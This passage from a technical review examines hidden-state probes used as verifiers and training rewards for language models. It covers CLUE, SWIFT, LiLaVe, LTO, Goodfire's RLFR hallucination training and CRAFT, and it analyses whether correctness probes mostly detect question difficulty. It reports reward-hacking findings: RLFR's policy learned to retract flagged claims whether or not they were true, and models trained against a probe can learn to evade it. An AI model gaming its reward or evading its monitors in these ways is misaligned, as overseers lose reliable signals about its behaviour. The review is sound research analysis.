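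On Nemotron's WebInstruct solutions, CLUE is eight points less accurate than giving every solution the same verdict. Its scores might still rank the solutions usefully, because the low accuracy could come from CLUE's boundary, which is midway between the centroids however rare correct answers are. Liang and colleagues do not report an AUROC, which would show how well the scores rank the solutions. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published at ACL, limits its claim to tasks with a reliable signal of success or failure, such as a checker or a reference answer.

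### Choosing among 64 answers

To choose an answer, a verifier must rank solutions to the same problem. Liang and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem and ranked them by distance to the success centroid. They added a third model, DeepSeek-8B, and a third test, GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The centroids still came from mathematics problems. One baseline, DeepConf, selects solutions by a confidence score computed from the model's token probabilities.

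| Model | Test | Random pick | Majority of 64 | DeepConf | CLUE's first choice | Majority of CLUE's top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 45.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 36.7% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | GPQA | 41.9% | 44.4% | 40.2% | 46.5% | 44.4% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
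| Polaris-4B | AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 80.0% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Polaris-4B | GPQA | 55.2% | 56.6% | 55.7% | 52.5% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 87.1% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 75.8% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA | 54.9% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 56.6% | 62.6% |

The abstract highlights the rise from 56.7% to 70.0% in the first row. AIME has 30 problems a year, so this is a rise from 17 problems to 21. Only 23 of the problems had any correct solution among the 64, so 21 is still a good result. But the gain could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good and disagreed on just four problems, CLUE would get all four right one time in 16.

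CLUE's first choice beats the full majority vote in four rows, ties in two and loses in three. On GPQA with Polaris, it does worse than a random pick. A vote among CLUE's top 16 is more dependable, beating the full vote in seven rows and never falling below it. Three of those seven gains are a single AIME problem each, and the three models answered the same problems, so the rows are not independent tests. Still, the pattern suggests that closeness to the success centroid can improve a vote, though it is not a good replacement for one.

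The vote among the top 16 also matches or beats DeepConf in every row. The gaps are largest on Nemotron and close to zero on DeepSeek-8B. Liang and colleagues attribute this to smaller models being poorly calibrated, which makes their token probabilities a worse guide to correctness.

### SWIFT scores every token

CLUE uses hidden states at only two positions in a trace. SWIFT, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, uses every token. For each token t, it joins the hidden states of all the layers into one long vector h_t and computes a reward r_t and a gate g_t:

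r_t = w_r · h_t + b_r

g_t = σ(w_g · h_t + b_g)

The gate lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much the token counts. The score of the whole answer is the weighted average

R = Σ_t g_t r_t / Σ_t g_t

with a small constant to prevent division by zero. If three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and 0 and gates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 1.7/1.5, or 1.13, whereas the plain average of the rewards is 0.33. Training adjusts the weights so that σ(R) moves towards 1 for correct answers and towards 0 for incorrect ones.

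For Llama-3.1-8B, h_t joins the token's initial vector and the outputs of 32 layers, so it contains 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 numbers. The two weight vectors together have about 270,000 parameters, while the reward models Guo and colleagues compared them with have between 6.7 and 13 billion.

SWIFT's labels came from comparing final answers with references. Guo and colleagues trained it on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight solutions to each, and tested it on 500 questions from the same dataset. The test problems therefore closely resemble the training problems. With answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

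| Dataset | One answer | SWIFT, best of 4 | SWIFT, best of 16 | SWIFT, best of 64 | Best other reward model, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.2% | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% | 53.4% |
| GSM8K | 80.4% | 90.6% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 53.6% | 69.6% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 79.2% |
| Imbue (code comprehension) | 47.6% | 74.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 61.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% | 83.2% | 78.6% |

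On a sixth dataset, about tracking coin flips, several methods score close to 100% with this model. To test whether SWIFT wins only because it trains on the right data, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one of the large reward models, Eurus-7B, on the same datasets. Averaged over three answering models and three values of N, SWIFT still scored higher on MATH (57.5% to 51.1%), but the two were close on GSM8K (89.0% and 88.4%).

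SWIFT also outperforms a version that uses only the model's scores for the next token, before the softmax. That version averaged 52.8% on MATH, compared with 45.7% for a single answer, so the output scores alone provide about three-fifths of SWIFT's gain. The rest could come from richer information about the reasoning, but the tokens with the highest and lowest contributions were often numbers, mathematical symbols, words such as "answer" and "boxed", and the marker that ends the response. Some of what SWIFT learned may be whether the model finished its answer in the usual format.

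The main tables compare SWIFT only with other reward models and omit the majority vote.

### LiLaVe, Latent Thinking Optimization and the majority vote

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison. Its verifier, LiLaVe, reads the hidden states of an answer's last 16 tokens at five layers. For each of these 80 states, a set of decision trees estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and LiLaVe averages the estimates. The labels came from an automatic check of final answers. Each verifier's training data came from 1,000 questions, and the main tests used other questions from the same dataset or a close variant.

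LiLaVe ranks answers well, with a pooled AUROC of 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500. A score based on the probabilities of the last tokens reached 0.67, and two 8-billion-parameter language models used as verifiers reached 0.79 and 0.90. Yet choosing the answer with the highest LiLaVe score became less accurate than a plain majority vote as the number of samples grew towards 16. Piotrowski and colleagues suspect this is because a larger set of samples is more likely to include false positives, wrong answers with high scores. Weighting each vote by its LiLaVe score gave the best results on all four datasets, though on the two built from grade-school problems the gain over a plain vote was small and shrank with more samples.

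Latent Thinking Optimization (LTO), from the 2025 paper of the same name by Du, Dong and Ning, did better against the vote. They developed it for Huginn-3.5B, an unusual model that by default runs its hidden states through the same block of layers 32 times before it writes the answer. The states start as random noise, so repeated runs can end in different answers. Du and colleagues trained a classifier on the states from five runs per problem, labelled by whether each run's answer was correct.

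LTO then samples N runs and repeatedly draws one at random. It accepts the drawn run with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the run's score and r_max is the highest score in the set. LTO always accepts the highest-scoring run if it is drawn, and a small β makes it unlikely to accept the others. The method doesn't change the model's parameters.

On GSM8K, LTO raised Huginn's accuracy from 32.6% to 38.5%, while a majority vote reached 33.3%. Its gains on the other datasets were between 1.7 and 4.0 points. The gains were larger on conventional models, where the classifier reads the states of successive layers. On GSM8K, Llama-2-13B rose from 30.6% to 53.4%, compared with 41.7% for a majority vote, and Mistral-7B rose from 36.8% to 56.5%, compared with 52.9% for the vote. Both models date from 2023 and make many errors on grade-school problems, so the classifier has a lot of room to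 improve their accuracy.

### Other questions and other models

Most of these results depend on having labelled answers to similar questions from the same model. LiLaVe's AUROC varies erratically when the test questions differ from the training questions. When trained on GSM8K, LiLaVe scored 0.84 on MATH500 and 0.87 on simple linear equations. When trained on MATH, it scored 0.72 on GSM8K and 0.53 on the linear equations, barely above chance, even though the equations are far easier than the training problems. LTO's classifiers transferred better. One trained on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved Huginn's performance on mathematics.

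Verifiers also need enough examples of both correct and incorrect answers. LiLaVe reached only 0.53 on MATH with Gemma 2 2B, and Piotrowski and colleagues attribute this to the model's accuracy of about 5%, which left few correct answers to learn from. The same shortage would arise on any task the model can rarely do, which is where a substitute for a checker would be most valuable.

CLUE's performance varied with how the model had been trained to reason. For two models trained to imitate worked solutions, a vote among CLUE's top 16 answers barely matched the full vote, or fell below it. CLUE did better on Nemotron and Polaris, whose training included reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning explicitly penalises wrong answers and so separates them from right ones in the hidden states. This is plausible, but the four models differ in many other ways, so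 comparing them cannot establish it.

A verifier can judge an answer using the hidden states of a model that didn't write it. Piotrowski and colleagues fed answers by Phi-3.5-mini to Llama 3.1 8B and applied the LiLaVe verifier built for Llama. The AUROC on MATH500 was 0.91, compared with 0.93 when LiLaVe used Phi's own states. On GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K, it was 0.83, compared with 0.79 using Phi's states. Much of the signal must therefore be recoverable from the question and the written answer, which weakens the idea that these verifiers mainly detect information about mistakes that is found only in the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer.

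### Why choosing is easier than training

Best-of-N picks from answers that the unchanged model has written, so even a badly flawed score can make a given answer at most N times as likely as it was in a single attempt. Suppose one answer in a million contains a trick that always gets the top score. With 64 samples, best-of-N would return an answer containing the trick at most 64 times in a million. If training instead doubled the trick's probability at each update, the trained model would use it almost every time after about 20 updates.

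Many ranking errors also have no effect on accuracy when the verifier only has to choose an answer. If all the candidates are right or all are wrong, every choice gives the same accuracy. On seven of the AIME 2024 problems, none of Nemotron's 64 solutions was correct, so CLUE could rank them in any order without lowering its accuracy. Training with GRPO on the same arbitrary ranking would still change the policy.

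Du and colleagues describe the trade-off with an objective that is also common in reinforcement learning. It is the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers, π, has moved from the original one, π_ref. The distribution that maximises it is

π(z) ∝ π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

where z is an answer with its reasoning and r(z) is its score. Take two answers that were equally likely at first, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. At β = 0.1, the first becomes 2.7 times as likely as the second, and at β = 0.01, about 22,000 times. As β approaches zero, LTO turns into best-of-N and always picks the top score in its sample.

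Du and colleagues warn that this works well only with a nearly perfect classifier. SWIFT's results suggest that the warning is too strong, but a bad score can do real damage even without training. When Guo and colleagues used Eurus-7B, before any fine-tuning on their data, to choose among Ministral-8B's answers to AQuA-RAT, accuracy fell as the choice widened:

| Candidates | Eurus-7B | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|
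| 1 | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| 4 | 48.4% | 75.2% |
| 16 | 34.6% | 75.8% |
| 64 | 27.2% | 78.0% |

The more answers are sampled, the more likely it is that a rare scoring mistake determines which one is picked. Suppose half of all answers are wrong and one wrong answer in 100 gets an undeserved top score. The chance that at least one such answer appears is 2% among four candidates and 27% among 64, and it is almost certain among 1,000. A training run can sample far more answers than that, so success with 64 candidates is weak evidence that such mistakes won't affect training.

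Training also changes the network that computes the hidden states. A verifier used for selection scores answers from the same model that supplied its examples. During training, the policy's hidden states change while the verifier's centroids or weights stay fixed, unless someone labels new answers and refits it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that SWIFT needs separate training for each language model, and after enough updates the policy is in effect a different model.

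## Can a probe's score serve as the reward in training?

A probe fitted to one model's hidden states may stop working once training changes the model. In RLFR, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, avoid this problem by keeping a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text that the policy generates, and the probe computes the reward from the copy's hidden states. They used the method to reduce hallucinations in long factual answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Hallucinations fell by 58%, but the original model achieves more than half of that reduction without the training when it runs with the same probes.

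### Finding the doubtful claims

The prompts came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and biography. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues wrote the questions for *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) to elicit long answers full of names, dates and numbers. Gemma answered each training prompt four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and looked them up on the web. It checked each claim twice and labelled it supported or unsupported only when the two checks agreed. Of almost five million claims, it labelled 65.5% supported and 22.9% unsupported, and left the rest undecided. Prasad and colleagues count unsupported claims as hallucinations.

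Two probes learned to reproduce these labels. The localisation probe marks where each claim begins and ends. The classification probe reads the hidden states across a whole claim, at layers 20 and 30 of Gemma's 48, and estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported. Both are larger than the logistic probe described earlier, because they use attention to weight the tokens.

When the classification probe scores a claim at 0.7 or higher, the policy receives a separate prompt that presents the answer as a student's work and warns that a grader has flagged the claim. The policy must choose to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and then write a short passage that does so. Prasad and colleagues call this passage an intervention, and a typical one begins "actually, let me check that".

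Before this training, Gemma did the task poorly. Of the claims that Gemini had labelled unsupported, it maintained 39.5%, retracted 12.8% and tried to correct 47.7%. Only 14.7% of the corrections succeeded, compared with 69.4% of the retractions.

### Turning a probe score into a reward

RLFR uses separate reward probes for retractions and corrections because a retraction only has to identify what was wrong, while a correction must also supply something true. Gemini graded about 490,000 corrections and 138,000 retractions by Gemma to provide the training labels. Each probe estimates the probability that Gemini would call a new correction or retraction successful.

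The frozen copy of Gemma also grades each intervention in words, judging whether it is legible and whether it is specific enough to be useful. In outline, the reward is a product:

R = legibility × substance × probe score

The first two factors are 0 or 1, so they work as gates. Under the full rule, an illegible or overlong intervention gets −0.2, and one that is vague, mentions the grading exercise, or maintains the claim gets 0. Any other intervention gets its probe score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. A correction that fails a stricter test of specificity can get at most 0.65.

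For retractions, the rule subtracts a penalty λ from the probe score, applies the same limits, then multiplies the result by 0.65. The penalty grows whenever retractions exceed 40% of the interventions. If λ is 0.1, a retraction with a probe score of 0.9 receives a reward of (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.65 = 0.52, while a correction with the same score receives 0.9.

The penalty exists because retracting is easier than correcting, and the policy found the easy option first. These figures give the share of correctly flagged claims that the policy resolved, averaged over three random seeds:

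| Training step | Corrected | Retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| 96 | 9.9% | 20.9% | 30.8% |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% |

By step 60 the policy was resolving three times as many claims as before, almost entirely by withdrawing them, and it made corrections less often. This pattern had reversed by step 96, presumably because of the growing penalty. At the end of training the policy resolved no more claims than at step 60, but it corrected six times as many.

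RLFR also inflates trivial reward differences much less than GRPO does. It subtracts the average reward of the 32 interventions on the same claim, but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of that group's. For example, if a group had only four interventions, with rewards of 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.500, and the batch's standard deviation were 0.2, the first intervention would get an advantage of about 0.004, compared with 1.73 under GRPO.

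One part of the rule favours retracting a flagged claim even when the claim is true. Maintaining a claim always earns 0, while even the worst legible and specific retraction earns 0.065. The reward probes can't correct for this, because Prasad and colleagues trained them only on interventions against unsupported claims. Before training, Gemma left between 29% and 43% of wrongly flagged true claims alone. After training, it left almost none alone. The policy had learned to abandon a claim whenever the first probe flagged it, whether or not the flag was right.

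### Where the 58% comes from

The headline figure applies to 999 held-out prompts and to best-of-32 sampling. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 interventions, the system takes the most common action among them, and the reward probe picks the highest-scoring intervention of that type. In counts per answer, the reduction breaks down as follows:

| Setting | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction added |
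|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy, interventions left in the answer | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, not counting resolved claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points reflect a change in how the model writes ordinary answers. This part is the most surprising, because the reward applied only to the interventions. Practice at repairing claims seems to have made the model a little less likely to make bad ones.

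The 35 points arise because the policy continues writing after each intervention. Once it has withdrawn an early mistake, it no longer builds claims on it, and having its own corrections in context may make its later writing more careful. The last 13 points come from the flagged claims that the policy corrects or retracts, minus the roughly 0.9 true claims per answer that it spoils. The finished answer still contains the original error, followed by the correction or retraction. Of the unsupported claims that the probes catch, the policy corrects 22%, properly retracts 36% and mishandles 42%.

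Much of the 58% reduction does not require training with a probe reward. In their announcement, Prasad and colleagues report a 24.9% reduction for untrained Gemma just from leaving interventions in the text. Counting the claims it resolves as well raises this to about 31%, calculated from the paper's full results. The trained policy reaches about 57% with a single intervention per claim. Training on the probe's score therefore accounts for roughly 26 of the 58 points, and best-of-32 sampling for one or two.

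Those 26 points still count in the reward's favor, because a simpler use of the same data did worse. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma directly on the data that had trained the reward probes. The fine-tuned model showed a 39.4% reduction with the detection probes running and interventions left in the text, and its ordinary answers did not improve at all. They evaluated that model with only one random seed, but the gap of more than 15 points is large.

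In an earlier version of the project, they also tried Gemma's own verbal grades as a reward, and the policy became more prone to hallucinate. Repeating the run with the final method would have cost too much, so they compared the two graders as selectors instead. Untrained Gemma generated 256 interventions for each flagged claim, and each grader was used to select one. The intervention selected using the reward probes resolved the claim 34% of the time, compared with 22% using Gemma's grades on a scale of 1 to 10 and 17% for a single intervention without selection.

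Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's hidden states rank the interventions better than Gemma can when prompted. But the probes were trained on more than 600,000 of Gemini's grades, while Gemma graded without any such training. A fairer comparison would use a text-based grader fine-tuned on the same grades. Without one, we can't tell how much the hidden states contribute.

### Checks for an empty gain

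A model can lower its count of false claims by making fewer claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) lists overly short responses among the degenerate solutions to factuality rewards, and describes an earlier reward that adds terms for detail and relevance to prevent them. RLFR's policy made almost as many claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6). With interventions left in the text, the number fell to 59.1, but this 7% drop is far too small to explain a 45% fall in unsupported claims.

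Counting claims does not show whether they have become vaguer, and some successful corrections are vague. In one of the paper's randomly chosen examples, the policy invented a 2010 study on cancer cells, then corrected this by stating that the study did not exist and that numerous studies had explored the topic. Gemini graded the claim as fixed. The replacement is true but much less informative than a real citation.

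In a blind test, Gemini compared answers from the trained and untrained models, with no interventions inserted, and preferred the trained model's in 50.9% of 999 pairs. Prasad and colleagues take this as evidence that training did not spoil the writing. But the instructions also asked Gemini to consider factual accuracy, and it could search the web. It still showed no clear preference for the trained model, which, by Gemini's own count, made 10% fewer unsupported claims.

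The policy scored within about a point of the original model on nine of ten standard benchmarks. Its score on the tenth, a broad test of knowledge called MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has some 14,000 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The tests could also have missed a real decline in mathematics. The original Gemma scored 23.3% on MATH in these tests, while Google reports 83.8%, so the evaluation probably marked many correct answers wrong.

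Leaving interventions in the text also causes a visible failure in about 3% of answers. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the policy corrected one detail, later wrote that it knew of no such case, and then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written. Prasad and colleagues did not train the policy to continue after its own interventions, and they expect that such training would solve the problem.

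### Reading the policy's text with a frozen model

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models trained against a probe can learn to evade it, which is the other reason for using a frozen copy. The policy writes an intervention, the frozen Gemma processes the text, and the probe scores the frozen model's hidden states, so the policy can influence its reward only through the words it writes.

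*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same safeguard when training a model to generate tasks, so that the reward depends on the task and not on the generator's changing hidden states. It also investigates using the worst-case score from several probes, so that the reward depends less on any one probe's quirks.

Once the copy is frozen, the reward no longer strictly comes from the policy's own hidden states. A fixed network processes a text, and a small classifier on top of it produces a score. A conventional learned reward model works much the same way, except that training usually adjusts the whole network. Obeso and colleagues found that probes built on one model can reliably detect hallucinations in text written by others, which helps explain why a frozen Gemma can still score text from a policy that has diverged from it.

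The safeguard therefore leaves RLFR open to reward hacking through the text itself, the risk that led DeepSeek-AI to avoid learned reward models for reasoning. Prasad and colleagues argue that a small probe is less able to learn a wrong rule than a large reward model. They also rely on the legibility gate and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. These defences worked over the 360 training steps, and the share of claims that Gemini graded as corrected was still rising at the end. They acknowledge that longer training might give a different result.

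The detection probes look weaker in use, where they read the policy's own hidden states, than in validation. The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. In use, with interventions left in the text, 85% of the claims it flagged were unsupported (precision), and it caught 56% of all unsupported claims (recall). AUROC covers every threshold, while these two figures depend on the fixed threshold of 0.7. In use, the probe also had to rely on claim boundaries from the localisation probe instead of Gemini's.

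Training seems to have caused little of the loss in recall. Without interventions in the text, recall was 0.61 on the trained policy's answers and 0.62 on untrained Gemma's, the latter calculated from the paper's counts.

The reward probes also worked on the trained policy's hidden states. Best-of-32 resolved about 55% of correctly flagged claims whether the probes ran on the policy's hidden states or the frozen copy's. In their announcement, Prasad and colleagues treat this as evidence that changing a model's behaviour is far easier than changing its representations. The experiment is a weak test of that idea because the reward never depended on the policy's hidden states, so training put no pressure on the policy to alter them.

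### One grader for the labels and the results

Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for all the probes. In the final test it also counted the unsupported claims, graded the policy's interventions and judged the blind comparison. The probes therefore approximate the judgments of Gemini with a search engine, using less compute, and the 58% measures improvement by Gemini's standard. If Gemini tended to reject obscure true facts because a web search doesn't find them, the probes would learn to flag such facts, the policy would learn to withdraw them, and the final test would count each withdrawal as a success.

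Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are largely consistent "by construction", and they respond to this concern with a manual audit. They repeated the web searches for more than 500 randomly sampled examples and assessed both the extracted claims and the labels. They do not report how often they agreed with Gemini, so readers have no error rate to apply to the results.

Obeso and colleagues give error rates for a similar procedure with Claude 4 Sonnet. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test on altered Wikipedia passages, the procedure found 80.6% of 904 planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. If Gemini made mistakes at those rates, about 8 of the 17.5 unsupported claims in an average answer by untrained Gemma would actually be true.

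Gemini's labels are probably better than that, because RLFR required two checks to agree and set undecided claims aside, whereas Obeso and colleagues counted them as hallucinations. But errors even half that size would matter, because the policy's ordinary answers improved by fewer than two claims each. Having people or an unrelated model grade the same test answers would show how much of the gain remains under a different judge.

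A probe that copies Gemini's judgement is useful because Gemini is expensive to run. Grading the 9.8 million interventions in the first 300 steps with Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,064 in search fees alone. Computing the rewards with probes took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs, which cost about $3,818 at $2.40 per GPU-hour. Neither figure includes the labels needed to train the probes. At the same price per search request, checking five million claims twice in batches of ten and grading some 660,000 interventions would add about $58,000. A first run with probes would therefore cost roughly a fifth to a sixth as much as a run with Gemini. Only later runs that reuse the probes would be about 90 times cheaper.

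Because of that price, no one has trained a policy directly on Gemini's grades to compare with RLFR. Such a run would show how much a policy loses by learning from the probe's scores instead.

### A geometric reward for safety

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, combine a reward from hidden states with scores from an outside evaluator throughout training. Their method, CRAFT, gives a higher reward when the hidden state at the last token of the model's reasoning points towards a learned centre for safe reasoning and away from one for unsafe reasoning. A third centre represents reasoning that needs to be re-examined. Further terms reward a final answer that the evaluator scores as safe, and agreement between that score and one read from the hidden state.

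On two sets of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals, CRAFT lowered the average harm score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 0.524 to 0.099. Without the geometric term the score was 0.353, and without the outside evaluator's term it was 0.279, so both contributed. As in RLFR, training and evaluation used some of the same tools. The StrongReject scoring method supplied part of the reward and was also the main measure of safety in final answers. Luo and colleagues confirmed the results with Llama-Guard, which they call an independent evaluator, but it had also validated the labels that define the safe and unsafe centres.

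## Do correctness probes detect a right answer or an easy question?

A probe can get a high AUROC just by recognising which questions a model usually answers correctly, which doesn't help rank rollouts on the same prompt. Most probe studies report a single AUROC pooled over attempts at many problems, as Piotrowski and colleagues did for LiLaVe. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates recognising easy questions from recognising right answers, and finds that a published type of early probe recognises almost only easy questions. The evidence is more favourable for probes that read later text, but much of it is less direct.

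### Splitting the AUROC

AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt, and Bulut sorts these pairs by whether both attempts are at the same problem. If λ is the fraction of pairs that are, then

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

Take again the model that solves an easy problem nine times in ten and a hard one once in ten. Give every attempt its problem's pass rate as a score, 0.9 or 0.1. The 10 correct and 10 incorrect attempts make 100 pairs:

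| Correct attempt | Incorrect attempt | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy problem | easy problem | 9 | tied |
| hard problem | hard problem | 9 | tied |
| easy problem | hard problem | 81 | ranked correctly |
| hard problem | easy problem | 1 | ranked wrongly |

Here λ is 0.18. The within-problem AUROC is 0.50, because every pair is tied, and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

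λ shrinks quickly as the number of problems grows. Suppose there are 50 problems of each kind, again with ten attempts each. Only 900 of the 250,000 pairs come from the same problem, so λ is 0.0036. If the score also ranked the attempts within each problem perfectly, and nothing else changed, the pooled AUROC would rise from 0.900 to 0.902. A reader could not tell from the pooled AUROC whether the score was useless or ideal as a GRPO reward.

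Pooled AUROC can also understate how useful a score is as a reward. Suppose a score ranks attempts perfectly within each problem, but the same large random number is added to every score for a given problem. Its pooled AUROC would be near 0.5, but it would still work well under GRPO.

Many studies collect only one attempt per problem, which makes λ exactly zero, so no analysis of the pooled AUROC can recover the within-problem part.

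### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut measured how high an AUROC difficulty alone can produce, using 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. He scored each solution by the pass rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, without using the solution's text or hidden states. For 92% of the problems, the score was based on only one other attempt. The AUROC was 0.873. On 64 GPQA questions, with 256 answers each from Llama-3.3-70B, the same method reached 0.917.

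All of this comes from differences between problems. Within a problem, the score ranks every wrong attempt above every right one. For example, if nine of ten attempts are right, each right attempt has eight right answers among the other nine attempts, while the wrong attempt has nine.

According to Bulut, published AUROCs for probes of reasoning range from 0.79 to 0.95, so difficulty alone could account for many of them. This doesn't prove that it does, because the pass-rate score relies on graded answers to the same problem, while a probe has to infer difficulty from hidden states.

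### A probe on the first four tokens

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models solve 1,500 MATH problems, once each, and trained a logistic probe on the last layer's hidden states near the start of each solution. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. Baselines using next-token entropy and the length of the text so far never exceeded 0.59.

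But half of David's problems came from the two easiest of MATH's five levels, and half from the two hardest. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy half and 32.1% of the hard half. At these rates, scoring every easy problem 1 and every hard one 0 would give an AUROC of 0.77. The entropy and length baselines don't include the problem's difficulty level, so a probe that beats them may still be detecting difficulty.

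David tested each half separately, and at four tokens the AUROC was 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones. This only partly controls for difficulty, because each half still mixes two levels and many topics, so a probe could still do well by detecting which problems are easier.

Bulut repeated the experiment on a public dataset that allowed a full control. It contains 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Bulut ran the recorded text back through the model to get its hidden states, then fitted a probe following David's method. He computed the pooled AUROC on eight solutions per problem. For the within-problem AUROC, he used all 256 solutions to each of the 22 problems that had enough of both right and wrong answers. These problems accounted for 94% of all the failures.

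| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

At four tokens the pooled result almost matches David's, but within problems the probe is no better than chance. The within-problem 95% interval is 0.466 to 0.527, narrow enough to rule out a useful average signal for this probe. None of the ten positions Bulut tested gave a result distinguishable from 0.5.

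The pooled AUROC also falls rapidly as the model writes. Bulut suggests that the first hidden states still reflect the prompt, including how hard it is, and that later tokens overwrite this information. David's results fit this explanation less well, because his AUROC stayed around 0.8 past 100 tokens. Bulut's probe learned from only 128 distinct problems, compared with David's 1,500, so it may have been worse at recognising difficulty once the signal became fainter. Bulut reproduced David's finding at four tokens but did not find that it persisted.

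### What remains within a problem

A probe trained on many problems will mostly learn to recognise difficulty, because that is the easiest way to separate its training examples. It could then miss a weaker signal of whether an individual attempt is correct. To test for that signal, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, which removes whatever the attempts at a problem have in common. The new probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at four tokens, peaked at 0.556 at 32 tokens and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 afterwards.

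He also trained a separate probe for each problem. At four tokens, these probes worked well on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92. Those three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. On the problems the model usually failed, the separate probes did not distinguish failed solutions from successful ones.

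Bulut planned both checks after seeing the main results, so they are exploratory. They suggest that some information about the attempt is present from the start, but mostly on problems where failures are rare and unusual. A GRPO group of eight rollouts on such a problem will often contain no failures.

Bulut also tested whether signals from early in a solution add anything to what the question already reveals. The question-only baseline was a classifier that used the problem's difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text, and which of two small models was answering. A second classifier also used 15 statistics from the first 512 tokens of the solution, such as the average entropy and how much the hidden state changed between tokens. Bulut fixed the whole procedure before looking at the test data. The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with a 95% interval from −0.054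 to +0.167.

This result is weak evidence against early signals. The interval includes zero but also a gain large enough to matter. The test had only 33 solutions to 17 problems, and removing the difficulty level from the baseline, which should have made it worse, raised its AUROC to 0.91. The 15 statistics also discard most of the hidden state, so a probe on the full vectors might have found more. Bulut treats this test as supporting evidence and relies mainly on the comparison within problems.

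That comparison covers only one model and only mathematics. To save memory, Bulut stored each of the model's parameters in four bits. This compressed version's top prediction matched the recorded text on 90.6% of tokens, so its hidden states only approximate those of the model that wrote the solutions. More importantly for rewards, the probe used at most the first 512 tokens of solutions that could run to about 32,000, whereas Latent-GRPO, CLUE and LiLaVe all use hidden states from the end.

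### Probes that run before the answer

Other researchers have measured difficulty on purpose, with probes that run before the model writes anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a mass-mean probe on the hidden state at a question's last token to separate questions the model would answer correctly from the rest. They trained this probe on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical representation of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The ranges cover six answering models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

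| Test questions | AUROC, hidden-state probe | AUROC, text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
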